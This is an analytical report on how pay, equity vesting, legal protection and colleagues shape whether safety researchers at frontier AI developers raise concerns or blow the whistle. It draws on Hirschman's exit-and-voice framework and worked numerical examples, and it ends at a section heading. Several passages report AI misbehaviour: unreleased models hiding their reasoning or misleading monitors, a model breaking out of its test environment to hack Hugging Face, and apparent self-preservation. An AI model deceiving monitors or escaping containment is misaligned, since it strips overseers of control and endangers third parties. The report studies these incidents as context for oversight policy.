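# Incentives, Sanctions and Whistleblowing in AI Developers' Safety Teams

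## Safety teams and the choices of an employee with a concern

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of their technical staff make the models more capable or turn them into products. The safety team is the staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm the models could do. Companies usually split this work among several groups, with names such as alignment, evaluation or preparedness.

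Safety team members sometimes conclude that their employer is doing something dangerous. Whether they speak up, and to whom, also matters to the public, which has few other ways to learn about a model that only employees have used. Pay, contracts, the threat of dismissal, legal protection and the behaviour of colleagues all affect their choice.

### What safety teams do

One of the fuller descriptions comes from Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, present their AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning risk to the survival of humanity. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.)

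Part of the team's job is to monitor models at work. Current models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and the team studies how well a monitor can detect bad intentions by reading those steps. With Google's security staff, it has built monitoring into AI agents that the company uses internally. Other researchers take a situation from real use, give the model an opportunity for sabotage and record whether the model takes it. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. In one case they traced behaviour that looked like self-preservation to ambiguous instructions, so their work can resolve concerns as well as raise them. The team also contributes to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on which model capabilities call for which security and deployment measures.

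Anthropic's Alignment team studies the risks of models and ways to keep future ones honest and harmless, while its Frontier Red Team studies what models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. When Anthropic founded a separate safeguards group, it said the group would work on monitoring and on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers offensive hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

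Much of this testing takes place before release, so safety staff can know about a danger months before anyone outside does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release such models, and some fear that executives will put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and they disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI's spokesperson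 pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when this costs it money.

Published research gives outsiders only part of what insiders know. Shah and Farquhar note that most of their team's work on developing mitigations is unpublished.

### Dependence on the employer

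In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, people like them are among the few who can hold the companies to account. But they also depend on those companies for nearly everything that makes their work possible.

Safety researchers depend on their employer first for the means to do their research. A recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, advertises access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which allow research that would be hard to do elsewhere. It also stresses the team's influence, since a small group sets the approach to AGI safety for all of Google. A researcher who accepts that argument has a reason to protect their standing and save objections for the case that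 matters most, and may keep putting them off. Cooperation with product staff adds to the pressure, because a bad safety finding could delay their launch. Shah and Farquhar say that their team now concentrates on getting its methods into production and works closely with the groups that build Gemini, Google's main model.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers why staff might censor themselves even with reviewers the company has invited in. The paper cites research on dishonesty in groups that share a reward, and suggests that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Staff may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or creating legal liability for the company. A frank memo could become evidence that people knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly, which may help to establish negligence in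 a later court case.

Safety researchers who investigate an incident may work especially closely with material that the company wants to protect. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' hack of the software company Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the three dispute this and say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers.

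### Exit, voice and silence

The standard terms for this kind of predicament come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation declines, its members or customers can leave (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person slow to leave.

For an employee of a frontier developer, the two responses include several courses of action. What the employee risks with each depends partly on unvested shares, which the company has granted but the employee does not yet own.

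| Option | Exit or voice | Who learns of the concern | What the employee may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Neither | Nobody | Nothing at once |
| Raise it internally | Voice | Managers, perhaps the board | Standing with managers, at worst the job |
| Tell a regulator | Voice | Officials | The job; money, if the company sues over confidential information |
| Go public while employed | Voice | Everyone, including rivals | The same, and future work in the industry |
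| Resign quietly | Exit | Often nobody | Salary, unvested shares, access to models |
| Resign and speak | Both | Everyone | The same, and future work in the industry |

Hirschman warns in his book that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained most effectively had they stayed. In one of his examples, public schools lose their most demanding critics when the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. A safety researcher with offers from other companies is in a similar position. Each departure is reasonable for the person who makes it, but the team that remains may be less inclined to object.

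Loyal employees stay longer and spend the time arguing, which helps if managers are open to argument and wastes months if they are not. But managers have more reason to listen to someone they could lose. Raising concerns internally therefore works best when employees can leave but would give something up by doing so.

Hirschman's later essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980, first published in 1974) adds that a complaint gives an organisation detailed information about what is wrong, whereas a silent departure gives it almost none. If dissatisfied customers circulate among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and may never notice the discontent. Frontier developers recruit from one another, so worried researchers could move between them in the same way without any company's headcount falling. Hirschman thought voice most valuable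 where producers do not yet know how to supply what people want. AI safety fits that description closely because, according to Mills's sources, researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models.

### A decision rule

A simple rule from the economics of choice under risk puts these considerations together. An employee speaks when the expected good of speaking exceeds its expected cost:

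**speak if d × V + R > q × L + c**

- *d* is the rise in the chance that the problem is fixed if the employee speaks.
- *V* is the value that the employee puts on fixing it, in money: the most they would give up to see it done.
- *R* is any reward for speaking.
- *q* is the chance of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm because the worker raised a concern.
- *L* is the loss if retaliation comes.
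- *c* covers other costs, such as legal fees, time and strain.

A hypothetical employee values a fix at $5 million and thinks that speaking up would raise the chance of one by five percentage points, so the expected benefit is 0.05 × $5 million, or $0.25 million. Retaliation would cost the employee $2 million in lost pay and shares, and R and c are both zero. If the chance of retaliation is 0.3, the expected cost is $0.6 million and the employee stays silent, but if it is 0.05, the expected cost is $0.1 million and the employee speaks up.

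The danger and the employee's concern about it are the same in both cases. Only the risk of retaliation differs, and the employee's decision changes when that risk reaches 0.125. In the first case, where q is 0.3, the employee would speak if the reward were more than 350,000 dollars, if L fell below about 833,000 dollars, or if the warning raised the chance of a fix by more than 12 percentage points.

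The numbers depend on how the employee raises the concern. Suppose the 0.3 applies to going public, and telling a manager would raise the chance of a fix by only two percentage points but carry a 3 per cent risk of retaliation. The expected good is then 0.1 million and the expected loss 0.06 million, so the employee will tell the manager but not the press. If the employee resigns first, the company can no longer dismiss them, so L shrinks to the losses the company can still impose, but the lost salary and unvested shares now belong in c. The former employee also stops seeing new evidence, and d may fall as their knowledge becomes outdated.

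Uncertainty about the facts affects d, which combines the employee's judgements of whether the danger is real and whether anyone will act on the warning. If the employee in the example sees an even chance of having misread the tests, d drops to 0.025 and the expected good to 125,000 dollars, which is barely enough even when retaliation is unlikely. A false alarm also harms colleagues and makes the next warning less credible. Some of the silence in safety teams may therefore come from honest doubt, which an outsider cannot easily tell from fear.

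The rule is hardest to apply to V. Some safety researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Putting a money value on preventing that would make V so large that even a tiny d would justify speaking, yet people who hold this belief often say nothing in public. They may think that their own voice would change nothing, expect a colleague to take the risk, or not reason in this way. Duty does not fit the formula well either, and loyalty to colleagues has no obvious money value. A person who feels bound to warn will not first estimate the effect, and a person who has promised confidentiality may feel just as bound to keep quiet.

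Hirschman came to doubt that voice is always a cost. In the 1974 essay he recalled the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, when people wanted to take part for its own sake. In the rule, this means c can be negative. He expected this where the public interest is at stake. For example, buyers who would abandon an ugly car complain about an unsafe one. He also thought the desire for public action was far less stable than ordinary tastes and prone to sudden surges.

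The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that employees of several AI companies began to organise in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and that some pressed executives for a pause. One colleague said in a group chat that the warning was what they had all been saying. The workers had learned little new about the danger. They may have spoken up because doing so had become more rewarding, or because it looked safer once others were doing it. The newspaper's dozen interviews are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

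### Dangerous without being illegal

Whistleblower statutes mostly protect workers who report a breach of law, such as an accountant who finds falsified books. A safety researcher is more likely to have a test in which a model evaded its monitor, or a judgement that the company has allowed too little time for evaluation. Both can point to serious harm without any breach of law. The signatories of the 2024 letter gave this as their reason for finding ordinary protections insufficient. Bullock and Arnold (2025) place that complaint in the wake of the controversy over OpenAI's exit contracts.

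Breaking a company's own rules may not be illegal either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following its safety policy's protocol. If the policy is voluntary, an employee who reports the breach may not be reporting anything illegal. New laws are narrowing this part of the gap, and OpenAI published its 2026 framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements.

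An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems through a previously unknown vulnerability. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw the escape and warned a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would protect that person. They propose protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

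Competent researchers can disagree about whether the same test results show a danger, and a company might fairly complain that a loose standard would let anyone who lost an argument over a release take confidential material to the authorities. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The danger must also be "specific", which would exclude general unease about AI. Some cases would still be hard to judge, particularly where the evidence is a forecast of what the next model will do.

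Until the law covers such warnings, the gap affects several terms of the decision rule. An employee who suffers retaliation has a weaker claim to compensation, which keeps L high. Managers who know this have less reason not to retaliate, which raises q. The official who receives the warning may have no power over lawful conduct, which lowers d.

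## Pay, equity and the cost of leaving

In the decision rule, L is what an employee loses if the company retaliates. For staff at a frontier developer, L is mostly shares. A dismissed researcher with a good record can often find another salaried job within months, but unvested shares go back to the company when the researcher leaves. An employee who resigns in protest is certain to lose the same shares, so they count as part of c.

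### The parts of a pay package

Salary is the smallest part of L. A researcher who earns $400,000 a year and takes six months to find an equivalent job loses $200,000, which is small compared with the equity.

Equity comes mainly as stock options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so the holder gains if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions. The usual condition is staying at the company for a set time, typically four years. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, Anthropic's units turned into shares only if the company also went public. Until November 2026, an employee could complete the required service and still not own the share.

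Many grants begin with a cliff, a minimum period of service before anything vests. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. If he had left in the eleventh month, he would have kept none of the options.

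Without further awards, L would shrink every month until the grant ran out. Technology companies commonly prevent this with refresh grants, new awards to existing staff that each have their own vesting schedule. An employee halfway through a $4 million grant has $2 million left to lose, and a $2 million refresh grant restores L to $4 million. A retention bonus, which pays someone for staying until a set date, works over a shorter period. The whole bonus is part of L until that date and then drops out, unless the company can reclaim it from people who leave soon afterwards.

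Stock in a private company is hard to sell, and a tender offer turns vested shares into money that the company cannot affect. But the company decides when to hold an offer, who may take part and how much each person may sell, so former employees who still hold shares have a reason to stay on good terms with it until the next sale. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, with a cap of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In its next, far larger offer, in April 2026, holders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From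 SpaceX* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI's sales have been bigger still.

### The arithmetic of vesting

For example, if a $4 million equity grant vests monthly over 48 months, about $83,000 vests each month. An employee who leaves after month 18 keeps $1.5 million and forfeits $2.5 million. If the share price has doubled since the grant, the forfeited part is worth $5 million.

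A 12-month cliff changes the result only in the first year, as the table shows for the same grant.

| Job ends after month | Loss without a cliff | Loss with a 12-month cliff | Loss with the cliff if the shares have doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.58 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 11 | $3.08 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 12 | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| 18 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
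| 36 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The vesting cliff adds most to a dismissed employee's losses in month 11, when it costs them a further $917,000. An employee who plans to resign can avoid that loss by waiting a few weeks, but one facing dismissal cannot choose the date. A manager who wants to dismiss a difficult new employee saves the company money by doing so before the first anniversary.

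The hypothetical employee in the decision rule expects a benefit of $250,000 from speaking up. With $2.5 million to lose, the employee stays silent if the chance of retaliation is above 10 per cent. That threshold falls to 5 per cent if the shares have doubled in price. By month 36, at the original share price, it rises to 25 per cent.

A rising share price can therefore increase the value of an employee's unvested shares even as fewer remain to vest. Anthropic's shares went from $25.91 in the April tender offer to $83 when the company went public seven months later. An employee with 30 months of vesting left in April had $2.5 million in unvested shares at the tender price. By November only 23 months were left, but the unvested shares were worth about $6.1 million. The company had as much reason as before to listen to this employee, but the employee now had more than twice as much to lose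 by annoying it.

IBTimes UK reports that at the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would pay to exercise them. Holders could already exercise options accounting for $50.1 billion of this, and stood to lose the remaining $48.1 billion, roughly, if they left. Early staff hold much more than recent recruits, so an average per employee would be a poor guide to any one researcher's holdings.

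### What the companies pay

OpenAI paid its roughly 4,000 employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That was around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI's British arm had total staff costs of £258 million in 2025 for an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

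TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* uses figures from Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, or about $322,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, and nearly two-thirds of that was stock. This would come to about $1.3 million per employee over a year. That figure overstates take-home pay because it includes payroll taxes and benefits, but it omits restricted stock units, which Anthropic planned to start recording as a cost only in the quarter it went public. Their unrecorded cost was $23.7 billion at the end of June.

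Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups belong to much larger companies whose published pay figures cover all employees, so the evidence about them comes from individual offers. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have given AI researchers large equity packages with accelerated vesting, which some could turn into cash within months. Staff don't need a tender offer to sell, because both companies' shares trade publicly. Accelerated vesting also lowers L quickly, since a researcher who collects most of a grant in the first year has little left to forfeit in the second.

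The pay of safety staff and of people who build capabilities is easiest to compare at Anthropic, which advertises salary ranges. In March 2026, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) listed a range of $350,000 to $500,000. Two other Anthropic advertisements are undated. *Research Engineer, Pretraining* lists $350,000 to $850,000 for work on the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text. *Research Engineer, Universes* lists $500,000 to $850,000 for a role on a team that builds simulated settings in which models practise long tasks.

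The gap between capability and safety salaries used to be narrower. An older version of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed $315,000 to $340,000, and Anthropic once advertised pretraining work at $340,000 to $425,000. The top capability salary was then 25 per cent above the top safety salary, compared with 70 per cent in the newer advertisements. Some of the difference may come from seniority, since a wide range can cover both junior and very senior hires. The two kinds of work also overlap, as Anthropic describes the Universes team's goal as capable and safe agents. The ranges exclude equity, which makes up most of the pay.

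OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior AI risk post, at $555,000 a year plus equity. That salary is below the maximum for an engineer on Anthropic's pretraining team. If equity follows the same pattern as salary, safety staff give up somewhat less by leaving than their colleagues in capabilities do, and they also receive smaller counteroffers when they threaten to leave.

### The bidding for researchers

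In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began offering senior people at rival developers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, up to $1 billion. According to NDTV Profit, more than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, for some of its research and engineering staff.

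Younger companies also faced competition for staff. In January 2026, three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", although the start-up's smaller supply of computing power may also have contributed.

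Competition of this kind both raises and lowers L. Bigger grants mean more to forfeit, but a rival that wants someone badly can replace the shares that person leaves behind, so a quiet move costs almost nothing. A rival may be less keen on a researcher who has just accused a former employer of recklessness, since the next accusation could concern its own models. Bidding therefore lowers the cost of leaving quietly more than the cost of speaking out. It also seems to have favoured people who can make models more capable, and there is little sign of nine-figure offers to evaluation or preparedness staff.

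The contest for talent also changed the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). In December OpenAI told staff that it would drop the cliff altogether so that new employees could take risks without fearing that they would be let go before their first shares vested, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. For the $4 million grant, a six-month cliff adds at most $417,000 to L, compared with $917,000 for a 12-month cliff, and having no cliff adds nothing. OpenAI probably had bold technical projects in mind, but the change also protects a new employee who objects to a launch.

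### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Of the 980 million shares offered at $83 each, the company sold about 956 million and existing shareholders sold the rest. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company's first results as a public company, early in 2027. After that, most employees must use a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule, which is a written commitment to the number of shares, the price and the date. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale. Anthropic requires 60 days for many workers, and they can draw up plans only in a five-day window around each quarter's results.

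Many Anthropic employees will be unable to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The seven founders must wait longer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, their lock-up generally ends when Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first, though they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings about halfway through.

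A lock-up delays the sale of vested shares but does not take them away, and the terms cover former employees as well as current ones. A researcher who resigned the day after the company went public would lose their unvested shares but could sell the rest on much the same timetable as colleagues who stayed.

Researchers who can sell their shares can leave more easily. Before the flotation, a researcher might have had millions in shares on paper and still worried about paying rent. A person with $3 million in the bank can live for years without a salary, pay a lawyer and turn down a job with restrictive terms. In the decision rule, this mostly raises V, because people with money can give up more to see a problem fixed.

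Until they sell, however, employees now see every day how much money their caution could cost them. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, touched $115 and closed about 17 per cent above the offer price. The next morning they fell by as much as 10 per cent before the market opened, on fears that insiders would sell. Someone with 30,000 shares lost more than $500,000 on paper between the first day's peak and its close, which is more than the top advertised salary for an alignment researcher. Anyone who warns the public about a dangerous model in such a market may reduce the wealth of every colleague who has not yet sold, as well as their own, and colleagues who would once have been sympathetic may resent it.

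Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, said the trading plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with staff, because nobody can rush to sell on what they hear. Safety staff who know more can object sooner. But a 10b5-1 plan gives legal protection only to someone who had no important undisclosed information when setting it up. A researcher who has just found a serious fault in an unreleased model may have to wait until the company discloses it before setting up a plan, so the person with the strongest reason to speak may also hold the most unsold stock.

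### Giving the shares away

Anthropic has long attracted people who intend to give away much of what they earn, and it matches their donations of equity. Under its earlier terms, described in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, the company donated three shares for each one the employee gave, on up to half of the employee's equity grant. Newer recruits get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of the grant, according to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*. For a $4 million grant, the maximum gift and match total $8 million under the old terms ($2 million of it from the employee) and $2 million under the new ones ($1 million from the employee).

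Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company might add about $53 billion. The founders have separately promised 80 per cent of their equity, although Anthropic describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

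A donation match can give a generous employee a stronger reason to stay than personal wealth alone would. Suppose the company matches only shares that vest before the employee leaves. An employee on the old terms who has pledged half of the $4 million grant and leaves after month 18 forfeits $2.5 million, and their chosen charities lose another $3.75 million in matching shares. If the employee values a dollar to charity as much as a dollar in hand, the total loss is $6.25 million, compared with about $3.1 million on the new terms. Staying can also feel altruistic, and employees may find that motive harder to question than a wish for money.

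Pledges can also weaken the financial tie to the company. An employee who planned to give half away anyway loses only $1.25 million of personal wealth by leaving. Dismissal does not affect shares already transferred to a charity. The money may matter little to a donor who now thinks the company itself is the danger their gifts should reduce.

Pledging also brings some formal power. Anthropic gives employees a special class of share with votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi explains that these votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to elect a majority of the board. A researcher who has pledged heavily can therefore vote as well as speak up, but the vote counts only on those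 matters and in alliance with the founders.

OpenAI staff waited much longer to donate their shares, which employees of a private company cannot do without its cooperation. The company opened a donation window in November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months that had frustrated staff, and gave them little time to decide, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

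### Does equity buy silence?

The possible loss of equity gives staff a financial motive to stay silent, but the motive alone does not show how many stay silent because of it. People who say nothing leave no record, and those who speak out are the ones who were not deterred by the possible loss.

Anthropic's own hiring provides some of the best evidence that money matters. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted the thought made them unhappy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly worried about keeping staff who are committed to the mission when the rewards are so large. The question may screen out a few people,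 but candidates who have prepared for the interview know which answer the company wants.

The behaviour of existing staff is harder to interpret. The employees who described dangerous unreleased models to Mills did so anonymously, as people with a lot to lose would, but fear of a lawsuit or of their colleagues' anger would also explain it. Most of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive while a sale of employee shares was pending, but many of them also wanted him back for reasons other than money.

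Some people have risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, when refusing appeared to threaten even vested equity. By his own account, the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The Anthropic researcher whose public resignation prompted employees to organise in the autumn of 2026 left shortly before the flotation and would have forfeited any unvested shares. Equity therefore does not silence everyone, but such cases may be rare because the potential loss is so large. Most people with a mortgage would not stake 85 per cent of what they own on a disagreement with their employer.

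Defenders of equity pay can point out that employees with stock have more reason to prevent a disaster that would lower the share price, but this incentive can be weak. Suppose an employee holds $3 million in shares and finds a fault that has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that would halve the price. The employee's expected loss is $30,000. If delaying the launch to repair the fault would lower the share price by 3 per cent, the delay costs the employee $90,000. As a shareholder, the employee is better off launching without the repair unless the chance of the accident is above 6 per cent. Harm to people outside the company affects this calculation only to the extent that lawsuits, regulation or lost customers lower the share price.

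Equity gives staff no financial incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. If Anthropic's AI killed everyone, thezvi remarks, its stock and its bonds would "perform identically". Equity encourages safety most when the possible accident is medium-sized, but even then it favours some kinds of objection over others. A quiet report to a manager can protect the share price by getting the fault repaired, while a public warning is likely to lower the price even if the accident would never have happened.

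## Why safety researchers join, stay and resign

Equity gives safety researchers a financial reason to stay, but it explains little about why they join. Many could earn more building capabilities, and some think their employer's technology could cause human extinction. People who work on AI safety have argued for years over whether taking such a job helps. A researcher considering resignation has to weigh the same arguments again, usually knowing the company much better.

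### The case for joining

The most obvious reason to join is access to models. Researchers need an advanced model to test techniques for controlling such models, and outsiders usually get only the finished public version. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until 2024, wrote on leaving that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for his research.

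Researchers may give up some of their freedom to publish in exchange for this access. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). This made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, which is much of what safety researchers produce. DeepMind said it remained committed to publication.

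Other people join for influence. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told his biographer that when he sold the company to Google, he first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust. He later tried to build trust instead, so that he would have a seat at the table when a safety issue came up. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, quotes this remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He argues that a seat at the table should have produced at least one binding restriction when Google sold its AI to the American military, and that it produced none. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but outsiders cannot check this because a contract that an executive quietly blocked leaves no public trace.

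According to the replacement argument, if a worried candidate declines a job, the company will fill it anyway, perhaps with someone less careful. But if the best candidate would produce ten units of useful safety research a year and the runner-up nine, the best candidate adds only one unit by accepting. A capabilities researcher can use the same reasoning to excuse the harm of their work, since somebody else would do nearly as much of it. Anyone who discounts the harm this way should discount the good in the same proportion.

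However, candidates may differ more in character than in skill. If the best candidate would object to a dangerous launch and the runner-up would keep quiet, the company loses an objector by hiring the runner-up. In the decision rule, having that objector is worth d × V each time they would speak up, but nothing if they join, accumulate unvested shares and then keep quiet too.

According to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the usual argument among staff there is that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so Anthropic has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Coxon thought this was a gamble that nobody should start from a private company's chat channels. In *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a translation of his statement in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, he adds that hurrying to solve alignment during a race makes sense only for someone extraordinarily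 confident that no better course exists. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the companies and governments could agree to slow down, since someone who thinks they could has less reason to help one company win.

### The case against joining

One objection to staying is that a company can point to a respected safety team when it recruits, lobbies or reassures customers. Turner applies this objection to people who have made public promises. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner says that people who sign such a pledge, and then stay while their company sells AI without restricting that use, teach everyone that safety people will not act even when a company crosses their clearest line, so their next commitment carries less weight. Those who stay can answer that their position also makes their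 criticism more credible. When two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly backed Coxon's warning, nobody could dismiss them as disgruntled former staff.

Safety research can also speed up the technology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came largely out of alignment work and helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, argued in a 2023 essay that the effect on the pace of progress was modest, partly because companies would soon have found something similar. The same question arises when a team builds a monitor that makes an AI agent safe enough to sell, since the company can spend the revenue on a larger model.

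Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and capability conflict. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports their claim that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, though the consequences are worse when they do not. Both companies also hope that stronger models will help make later ones safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made that argument in a post days before Coxon resigned, but in it he also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured binding rules to slow it.

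Another worry is that the job changes how researchers think. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he sometimes sensed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and a colleague of several years might no longer notice it. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, gave some evidence that people don't grow complacent, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But senior people can remain frightened while coming to believe that building the technology is the right response, and that belief is what keeps them at work.

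### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

What a safety researcher can achieve also depends on the resources the company gives the team. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

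People familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that amount, and one said nobody had told the team how to calculate it. The commitment covered four years. The table compares the possible readings, assuming the secured supply provides 100 units of computing a year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
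| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 or 2 per cent for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. The leadership also repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors, according to Quartz's summary of Fortune's reporting. On the last reading in the table, OpenAI could say for as long as the team existed that it was keeping its promise. A researcher who joined for the promised computing power therefore had no agreed figure to cite when it failed to arrive.

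Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. OpenAI then dissolved their team and moved its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Leike urged his former colleagues to change the company's culture and said he was counting on them.

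*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself left that spring. His estimate depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff, and OpenAI publishes no figure to check it against.

### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

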